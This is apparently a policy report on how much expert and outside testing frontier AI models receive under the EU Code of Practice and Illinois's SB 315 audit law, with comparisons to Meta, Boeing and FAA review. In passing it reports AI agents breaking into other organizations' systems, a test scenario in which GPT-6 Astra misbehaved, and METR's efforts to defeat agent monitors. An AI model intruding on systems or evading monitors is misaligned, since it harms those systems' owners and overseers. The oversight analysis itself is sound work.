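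The Code's figure of 20 business days sets a duration but not an amount of work. Over that period, a team of 30 would work 4,800 hours and a team of two would work 320, so a company could cut expert hours by more than 90% and still meet the figure. The Code's provision on "adequate staffing" gives no number. A developer that hires outside evaluators may rely on their assurance that they have enough people, although an evaluator that wants the contract has a reason to give that assurance.

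The Code's four-week yardstick is also too short for some human trials, such as Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial. The Code says the time should suit the method, so it would require more time for such a trial. But a developer in a hurry can choose a method that fits into four weeks.

### Exemption for similar models

Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluators to test the model in addition to the developer's own staff. The requirement applies separately to each systemic risk, and the Code always includes four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

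The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out, or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The new model must not create a materially different danger or score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also be unaware of any other difference that would make the new model more dangerous, and must leave a wide margin for uncertainty. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

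This exemption can save experts from repeating a test on a model weaker than one they have already examined. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it compared Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview. The weakness is that lightweight benchmarks help decide whether outside experts examine the model at all. A saturated test can't distinguish a more dangerous model from its predecessor, and scores can fall as ability rises, as Mythos 5's did on one biology test. A single score like this would not justify an exemption, but it shows why a developer also needs people who can explain the scores.

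Small improvements could add up across a series of models that each skip outside testing, as they could with skipped uplift trials. If each model could serve as the reference for the next, five successive gains of 3% would produce a model 16% more capable than the last one outsiders tested. The Code arguably prevents this by requiring a reference model to have completed the full assessment, since an exempted model has skipped part of it. But the Code doesn't address such a series directly.

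Claude Mythos 5.1 is a realistic test case for the rule. Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its judgment of this model's biological risk. It could argue that the modest gain over Mythos 5, which an outside panel had tested, did not materially raise the risk. But Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 to be close to the threshold for novel weapons already, so a modest gain may be enough to cross it. An outside check would be most useful in such a case.

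### Exemption after a failed search

A developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator must show that it started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and that it promptly notified the evaluators it had identified. It may then go ahead without outside tests instead of waiting for an evaluator, as long as it accounts for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

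This exemption matters because experts are scarce. The chairs of the drafting groups described the market for world-class experts interested in government work as extremely tight. They noted that the UK's AISI used headhunters and unusually high pay to recruit from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers, governments and independent evaluators are therefore competing for some of the same people, and when a company hires an expert, there may be one fewer available to check its work from outside.

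As a rough estimate of the work the Code could create, suppose that ten developers each release five models a year that need outside testing, and that testing a model for one of the four risks takes a team 20 business days. That makes 200 evaluations a year for all four risks. A team that works 240 days a year can do 12, so the industry would need about 17 teams working with no breaks between jobs. In practice it would need more, because releases cluster and many evaluators specialize. SecureBio works on biological risks and Apollo on deception, so neither could simply take over the other's work.

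A developer could also cause its search for evaluators to fail by offering low pay or poor access. To judge whether the search was genuine, the AI Office needs to know who counts as qualified, which it was still working out when enforcement began. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July 2026 workshop about a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The AI Office selected 20 organizations to take part. It published the report in October and noted that its views might still change.

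### How much access outside testers get

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even a full working week would be a quarter of the Code's 20 business days. AISI received an early version of the model on September 22, 2025, seven weeks after the Act's duties took effect.

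Charnock and colleagues sorted outside evaluators' access into three levels, based on what they can do with the model, what the developer tells them and how long they have.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read answers and reasoning, including from versions without safety training | Basic facts about training data, safeguards and the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
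| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model and see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words | Also detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Large gains in ability |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal activity | Also full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

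The Code says that access should be "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues match the access levels to the Code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative", though this is their interpretation, not the AI Office's. On their reading, the testers of Sonnet 4.5 did not have enough time even for AL1.

Better access can make up for some lost time. An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its answers needs fewer samples to estimate how often it behaves badly. But evaluators still need time to study the extra information. With three weeks or less, they usually have to rely on existing tests because they can't build new ones or repeat those that fail. Such short deadlines favor automatable methods, which are ready to run on the first day, over work that begins with getting to know the model.

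The Future of Life Institute compared the outside testing of eight companies' models in late 2025, partly by asking the companies.

| Company and model | Outside testers | Longest access before release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named, including METR, SecureBio and AISI | More than two weeks, at most three |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo and AISI | Not given |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | More than three weeks, at most five |
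| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | More than five weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government academy | Not given |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | No outside testing mentioned | |

OpenAI's longest period was shorter than the Code's four weeks, Google's may have been long enough, and xAI's was longer than the Code suggests. The companies that reported the longest periods did not name their testers, so outsiders can't confirm the figures. A month later, Charnock and colleagues believed that no developer had given evaluators more than 20 business days, which conflicts with xAI's answer. The figures also cover only each company's longest arrangement, so other testers may have had much less time.

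Outside testers who had more time were not always more independent. Google's own staff judged how serious the testers' findings were and wrote the reports. OpenAI's testers could publish independently if they ran their tests on the released model, but OpenAI had the final say on what its system card included.

### Testing since enforcement began

Some tests were still short after the Commission's new enforcement powers took effect. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a month later, and Apollo tested it for three days, 15% of the Code's yardstick for testing time. This does not prove a violation, because the Code allows some flexibility and other evaluators may have had more time.

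Some outside testing stopped. On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK's AISI access beforehand, although similar US organizations had access. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out, according to Kelly (2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Three weeks later, AISI reportedly did not get access to new models from either Anthropic or OpenAI. The White House had asked both companies to wait until US authorities had tested the models, according to a Politico report cited in Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

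The September 22 releases show outside testers losing access for a reason other than competition. If Politico is right, a company with no rivals would have received the same request. The Code lets a developer choose any qualified, independent evaluator, so AISI is not guaranteed a role. But AISI wrote the scenario in which GPT-6 Astra misbehaved, so another tester could miss problems of that kind.

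The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the office had asked about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. A request for information is an early step, so it does not show whether either company broke the rules on testing.

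Even complete answers may be hard to judge. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office can't easily compare developers' justifications because the Code lets each developer decide what counts as adequate. She proposes a public list of the judgments every developer has to make, such as when to stop testing. The list would not create more expert hours, but it could reveal that one company regularly stops testing sooner than the others.

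Several heads of AI companies have proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company. They could begin while a model is still in training, so the 20 days would not have to delay its release. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask that the evaluators keep editorial control and that no payment depend on their findings. The signatories also want companies to embed several organizations with different expertise, which would improve the evaluations but occupy more of the few people able to do them.

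### Objections from industry

Many companies and trade groups objected to drafts of the Code. The German industry federation BDI complained of costly reporting and compliance burdens in *Risks to Europe’s Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", quoted in IT Pro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Neither complaint was specifically about expert testing.

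*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objects to a proposal that developers commit a set percentage of engineering hours to risk assessment. It argues that such a quota would lock in current methods and discourage automation in areas such as red-teaming. The final Code requires adequate staffing instead. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, lobbied for mandatory testing by qualified, independent third parties.

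The objection to the quota was sound. Counting hours rewards slow work, and the quota might not have protected safety staff for long. If a company set aside 5% of a million engineering hours, safety would get 50,000. If AI agents then cut engineering hours to 400,000, 5% would be only 20,000. Engineering hours are also a poor measure of safety work that needs biologists.

The submission also said that giving outside evaluators enough time, engineering support and broad access went far beyond existing practice. It argued instead for methods such as bug bounties and outside research after release. These can find flaws cheaply, but flaws found after release come too late to affect the decision to release the model.

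Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already let outsiders examine secret material. Companies can use temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements, and appoint one person to coordinate the visit. These measures convincingly address worries about leaks and staff time, but they do not shorten a four-week evaluation. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer tests may delay releases, and that a model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluators end up testing the wrong version.

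### Whether an automated evaluation would count

The Code judges an evaluation by its rigor and does not protect human labor for its own sake. Rigor means that the results must be valid, apply outside the test and be reproducible. Under an opening principle that favors innovation, if a developer can demonstrate equal or better safety by more efficient means, others should consider adopting them. This principle guides how regulators read the rules but does not exempt anyone from Appendix 3.

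Developers can already use automated tests during development, when lighter checks don't have to meet the appendix's standards. The full assessment before release needs a qualified team, but the appendix does not require the team to work by hand. Two qualified biologists could spend 20 business days running an automated system and studying its results. Measure 8.2 of the Code also requires companies to give the people responsible for risk both human and computational resources, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. A developer would therefore struggle to justify having computers but no experts.

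A developer that wants to replace an expert exercise would have to show that the automated version is at least as good, which probably means running both at least once. This is feasible for prompt injection, where OpenAI could count the successful attacks by GPT-Red and by people. It is much harder for biological weapons, because nobody can safely find out which evaluation was right. The Code is therefore likely to allow replacement sooner in red-teaming than in biology.

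If automated tests improve enough to finish in a day, developers will have a reasonable case for taking less than 20 business days, because under the Code the time depends on the evaluation method. The AI Office would then have to decide how long people need to analyze the results.

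## Illinois's annual audit law and the supply of auditors

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a yearly audit of the developer, whereas the EU Code concerns the testing of each new model. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

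The audit requirement applies to a company that has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The totals include later fine-tuning and the revenue of affiliates, so a developer can't easily avoid the audit by splitting up its training or its business.

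Like the EU Code, the act deals with extreme harm. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. To be covered, an incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the act closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The audit requirement is one of the few features Illinois added. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, says the requirement has "no analog in California or New York law".

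### What the auditor examines

From 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and responds to catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, the use of outside testers, and the risks from models that the company uses only internally. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework and met related duties, such as publishing a report on each new model. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough power to do their jobs.

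The act protects expert labor only where a developer has promised to use it, because the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework and does not have to test any model. If a developer commits in its framework to have biologists spend ten days examining every new frontier model, the auditor finds out whether they did. A developer that commits only to an automated test complies by running that test.

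A developer in a hurry could respond by promising less in its framework. It is allowed to weaken the framework at any time if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It could also make the framework flexible from the start. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already lets the company lower its requirements after a rival's release, and an auditor would presumably accept the use of that clause if it were properly announced.

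Still, an auditor could have settled some of the questions left open by the earlier cases, for example by asking OpenAI for the records of the fine-tuning tests that it had apparently run only on older models. The act entitles auditors to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can require auditors to read the materials on its premises and take no copies.

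The auditor's report must describe the methods, name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. It does not have to state how many hours they worked, although this information would make it much easier to see whether audits were becoming less thorough.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but it must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general can request the report, and the developer may redact their copy too. The auditor could therefore be the only outsider who sees all the evidence.

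### Thirteen models between audits

The seven Anthropic models listed earlier, from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.2, came out over 165 days, an average of 27.5 days apart. At that pace, the number of releases between two annual audits is

$$\frac{365}{27.5} \approx 13.$$

Many of these would be minor upgrades. The Fable models alone came out about 77 days apart, which makes about five a year.

Problems could take even longer than a year to become public. Suppose a developer skips a promised test in early January 2028, and an auditor waits until the year ends to review all of it, then takes 11 weeks. If the developer then uses its full 30 days to publish, the public learns of the missing test in mid-April 2029. At the same release pace, the developer would have released about 17 more models by then.

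An annual audit works better for things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a launch. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors periodically study a company's governance and safety culture in depth, and do further reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Software would continuously monitor the model's behavior and settings. Each finding would state its assumptions and expire automatically when they no longer held. Of these measures, SB 315 requires only the periodic study.

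### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

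The paper calls AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An SB 315 audit resembles AAL-2 in scope because it covers the whole organization. But if the developer chooses which documents the auditor "reasonably" needs, the auditor may have to trust the company almost as much as at AAL-1.

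Few people have experience with this kind of work. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and public products. Developers that offer confidential access usually negotiate a separate contract each time, and they can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. One of the most urgent challenges, according to the paper, is increasing the number of audit providers quickly without lowering quality.

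### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how much work a deep review takes. To estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours, or $440,000 at the $400 an hour assumed earlier. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

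METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined staffing data, employee surveys, training compute and benchmark results for released and unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Its work was therefore closer to a company audit than a model test.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On an index that combines many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

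METR also relied on people who could explain what had changed at Anthropic, because more computation would not have shown which of these figures to believe. One researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. METR made a rough guess that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration.

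Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Competition limited what the public could learn from the review, though it did not reduce the hours METR spent on it.

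Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, midway through and before METR had reached a conclusion. An auditor under SB 315 would have a legal right to the evidence they need, but that right might not cover evidence about compute allocation, because the act does not require developers to spend any particular share of compute on safety.

The review was most useful where METR could compare what Anthropic had published with what it had kept private. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the private version of the report that its central estimate was just below two and that it might plausibly have exceeded that. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from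 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

SB 315 auditors could make the same comparison between public statements and private estimates every year at every large developer, since they see the unredacted documents and the act forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The statement "Not yet by a factor of 2" may have been accurate, but an auditor could still tell the public that the private estimate was very close to 2.

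### How many auditors Illinois needs

METR's assessment took two and a half people 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. If the act covers ten developers and each audit takes as much work, the ten audits would take 275 person-weeks. Six people who each work 46 weeks a year could do that.

A proper compliance audit would probably take longer, because METR studied one question and the framework covers ten topics. If it took five times as much work, the industry would need about 30 auditors, and each audit would cost about $2.2 million. That is still far less work than outside testing under the EU Code, which the earlier estimate put at 17 full-time teams, because an auditor checks records once a year while the experts test every major model.

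The main problem is finding people who understand frontier models well enough to notice what is missing from the records and who don't depend on the companies. The total number of hours matters less. Demand will also arrive all at once, because the audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028 for every developer that already qualifies.

METR has the relevant experience. By early November 2026, it had published at least ten evaluations and reviews of developers that year, including two three-week attempts to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. But only one of the ten, a pilot study of AI agents, covered any company besides Anthropic and OpenAI, so the other large developers would have almost no earlier work with METR to build on.

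METR has enough money to do many more assessments. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, according to its funding update. At $400 an hour, that would pay for more than 160 assessments of the same size. But METR plans to spend the money on research and incident investigations as well as risk assessments, so it may not want to perform routine compliance audits.

Other organizations are entering the field. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. It has since given six METR employees workspace in its offices, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR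 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

These arrangements began more than a year before any Illinois audit is due, so competition has not stopped Anthropic from allowing more outside review. They also give more people the experience that SB 315 requires. An auditing firm qualifies if it has demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A large accounting or consulting firm could meet this condition by hiring a few specialists who might otherwise have worked for METR or a government institute.

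Models could do some of the auditing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, for consistency and to allow continuous monitoring. If a developer promises to run 40 tests on each of 13 models, software can check the 520 records and leave people to investigate the gaps. It is harder for software to determine whether employees feel free to delay a launch, and an anxious employee may tell an interviewer things that never appear in a document. SB 315 also requires a lead auditor to sign the report, so a person remains responsible for it.

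An auditor that uses the developer's own model for this work takes on another risk. METR used tokens from Anthropic for much of its data analysis, so a Claude model probably helped analyze evidence about its own maker. METR's researchers could check the results, but an auditor with less technical skill might not notice if the model overlooked something. Using another company's model would be an inexpensive safeguard, if the developer allowed its confidential data to be sent there.

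### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

SB 315 lets a developer choose and pay its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. But a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a different auditor the next year, and auditors know this when they write their reports.

Even an unpaid auditor would depend somewhat on the company it audits. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Other evaluators may hesitate to offend a possible employer.

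Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. They also want a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organizations that could gain business or influence from mandatory audits, including METR and Apollo, but they are asking for stricter rules for auditors as well as developers.

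SB 315 requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest but includes neither a waiting period nor an accreditation system. The state could remove much of the conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself and charging developers for them. It already has a way to collect the money, since the act makes large developers pay a fee to cover the cost of administering the law.

### Anthropic's draft bill and its critics

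Pritzker defended the Illinois act as a response to inaction in Washington. According to the Daily Herald, he said that Congress and the president should have passed something similar, but that too many of them were captive to special interests that profit from a lack of regulation. The act's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, called it a bipartisan way to put safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

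Congress could override the act before the first audit takes place. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The draft would replace state rules on outside evaluation, disclosure and incident reporting, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk.

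The draft goes further than SB 315 by having evaluators examine the models as well as the company. But it contains no standards or licensing for evaluators, who could certify themselves. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared it unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that also overrides state laws like SB 315 but sets requirements for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

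Bullock's worry about bothersome audits is more convincing than his worry about price. If a careless audit took 300 hours and a careful one 1,100, choosing the careless one would save the developer $320,000, about 0.002% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A company that size has little reason to care about the savings, but a much stronger reason to avoid an auditor who might report, just before a major launch, that it broke its own rules. The same criticism applies to SB 315, which requires auditors to be competent but doesn't require anyone to verify this in advance.

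Other critics objected that the draft would make it hard to block a dangerous model. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk, and the court would not have to defer to the department or the independent evaluators. Even excellent evaluations could therefore have little effect. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Nat Purser of AVERI, where Brundage also works, said that a law that overrides state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

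An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as sensible policies that the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems. Hashim also said the draft's provisions on company security and automated AI research were better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

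A developer can satisfy SB 315 by following a federal rule that Illinois has designated as equivalent, but only if that rule requires independent audits at least as demanding as the state's. A federal law that overrides state rules could remove that condition and leave developers with weaker audits.

### When every rival needs an audit

A simple inequality shows when a common rule changes a developer's decision. Let $b$ be the benefit the developer gets from a review, for example from preventing an accident. Let $c$ be the review's direct cost and $s$ the business the developer loses to rivals that skip theirs. Without a rule, the developer does the review only if

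$$b > c + s.$$

If a law makes every rival do it too, $s$ disappears, so a developer with $c < b < c + s$ would prefer to have the law.

In practice, some rivals may be outside the law's reach. If they would take a share $q$ of the lost business, and breaking the law costs a penalty $F$, the developer complies if

$$b + F > c + qs.$$

As an invented example, suppose the review is worth $5 million to a developer and costs $2 million, and skipping it would win $10 million in business from rivals. Without a law, the developer skips the review, because skipping is worth $12 million in saved costs and added business. Now suppose a law imposes a $1 million penalty for skipping, and only a fifth of that business would go to rivals the law doesn't cover if the developer complied. The developer complies, because the review's benefit and the avoided penalty total $6 million, while the review's cost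 and the lost business total $4 million. If half of the business would go to uncovered rivals, the cost of complying rises to $7 million, and the developer does better by breaking the law.

An annual audit loses a developer little business because it doesn't delay a launch, so a rule that binds all developers matters less for the audit than for testing before release. SB 315's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The maximum first penalty is more than the cost of a $440,000 audit but less than half the cost of the $2.2 million audit. But a developer couldn't skip an audit secretly, because it has to publish the report.

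The penalty does much less to protect testing. A developer that broke its own framework by skipping four weeks of tests would gain about $259 million on the earlier assumptions, and the maximum fine for a first violation would cancel less than three hours' worth of that gain. Any real deterrence would have to come from customers, investors or other regulators reacting to the auditor's report.

The act covers much of the competition described in the earlier cases. OpenAI's testers named Meta, Google and xAI as rivals. All three are American, and Meta and Google have revenues far above the threshold of $500 million a year. But a well-funded new company could train a frontier model before its revenue reached that level, and Illinois's attorney general would find it hard to collect a fine from a foreign developer with no business in the state. If such a developer publishes its model's weights,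 customers in Illinois can run the model on their own computers. The more customers regard those models as good substitutes, the more business a company risks losing to them while it waits for its experts to finish.

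## Legally required expert review at Meta, in aviation and in drug approval

No auditor has worked under SB 315 yet, so it is too early to know whether the law will keep skilled people working on safety. Older laws offer some evidence. Meta, aircraft manufacturers and drug companies are all legally required to put new products through a review, and in each case someone wanted faster reviews.

### Meta's product reviews

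Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reached an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2012 over its handling of personal information. According to current and former employees, the agreement requires the company to review its products for privacy risks. Until 2025, people did almost all of these reviews. They also checked whether a change could harm minors or spread false or toxic content. Risk assessors had to approve a change before it could reach billions of users.

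Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported for NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. According to internal documents, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" from an AI system, which would list the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met those requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but the product team would decide whether to ask for a human review. Meta was expanding the system in April and May 2025.

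Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that human experts would still handle new and complex issues. It was also auditing the automated decisions. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas too, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Meta can audit a sample of the AI system's decisions to estimate how often it is wrong, but such audits stop few individual mistakes. Suppose Meta makes 1,000 product changes, of which 50 carry a serious risk. Product teams send 100 changes to human reviewers, including 35 of the risky ones, so the other 15 are among the 900 that the AI system handles. If auditors recheck 5% of those 900, they will on average see fewer than one of the 15.

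Product teams also have little reason to ask for a human review, because Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. But he saw room for some automation, as did Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade. Harbath pointed out that people can do only so much in a given time.

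Allyn and Bond name competition from TikTok, OpenAI and Snap as one factor in Meta's 2025 cutback of human reviews, because it drove the company's broader push to use AI to move faster. They also describe a political change at Meta, which had recently ended its fact-checking program and loosened its rules on hate speech. Competition probably contributed, but Meta might have cut back the reviews without it.

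Under the plan, models do most of the reviewers' work, and the remaining reviewers can no longer hold up a launch by default. The FTC agreement did not stop Meta from starting the plan. As the employees described it, the agreement required reviews, and Meta evidently thought an AI system could do them. European law may have protected users in the EU somewhat better. An internal announcement said decisions about products and user data there would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland, though it did not promise that people would make each decision.

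### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

An aircraft manufacturer needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for each new design, but the FAA has never done all the checking itself. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a report for Congress, traces the use of private individuals for inspections and tests back to the 1920s. In 2005, the FAA set up the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, which lets employees of some manufacturers check that a design meets the rules and approve parts of it on the FAA's behalf. These employees are supposed to act independently of their company when they do this work.

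The FAA justifies the program by citing a shortage of expert labor. It argues that if company engineers handle routine approvals, its own staff can concentrate on new technology and the most serious risks. In 2021, the FAA's certification service had about 1,350 employees and oversaw about 1,600 manufacturers. The Seattle office that mainly oversees Boeing's airliners had about 40 employees.

In 2012, Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which affected the plane's stability, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing changed the design of MCAS in March 2016, and in September the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing. Airlines received the first planes in May 2017.

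MCAS relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 and again in March 2019, faulty readings led it to push a plane's nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA did not see the full details of how MCAS worked until January 2019, almost two years after approving the plane.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the process did not ensure that the ODA staff were independent enough, and the FAA's engineers struggled to balance their own certification work with overseeing Boeing. Boeing had known about part of the problem since 2016, when almost 40% of the ODA staff who answered a company survey said they had experienced undue pressure. Respondents also reported heavy workloads and uncertainty about their dual role.

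The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on information that could have made the plane safer, according to Business Jet Traveler. In some cases, an employee raised a concern inside Boeing in 2016 but did not tell the FAA. In its final report, the committee blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to its announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

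Pressure also affected the work of government employees. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

Some journalists reported that Boeing had rushed the certification to compete with the Airbus A320neo, which entered service in early 2016. If they are right, competition made it harder for Boeing's reviewers to object but did not lead Boeing to drop them, so a count of expert hours would not have revealed the effect.

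Congress had encouraged delegation for years, and in 2018 it told the FAA to use it fully to reduce delays. In December 2020, it changed course with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. According to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*, the FAA must now directly approve the company employees who act for it and appoint safety advisers to work with them. Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform* reports that the act prohibits undue pressure on these employees and that supervisors who apply it can face civil penalties. Congress also deleted a requirement that the FAA "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's procedures manual, according to the statute's notes on CustomsMobile.

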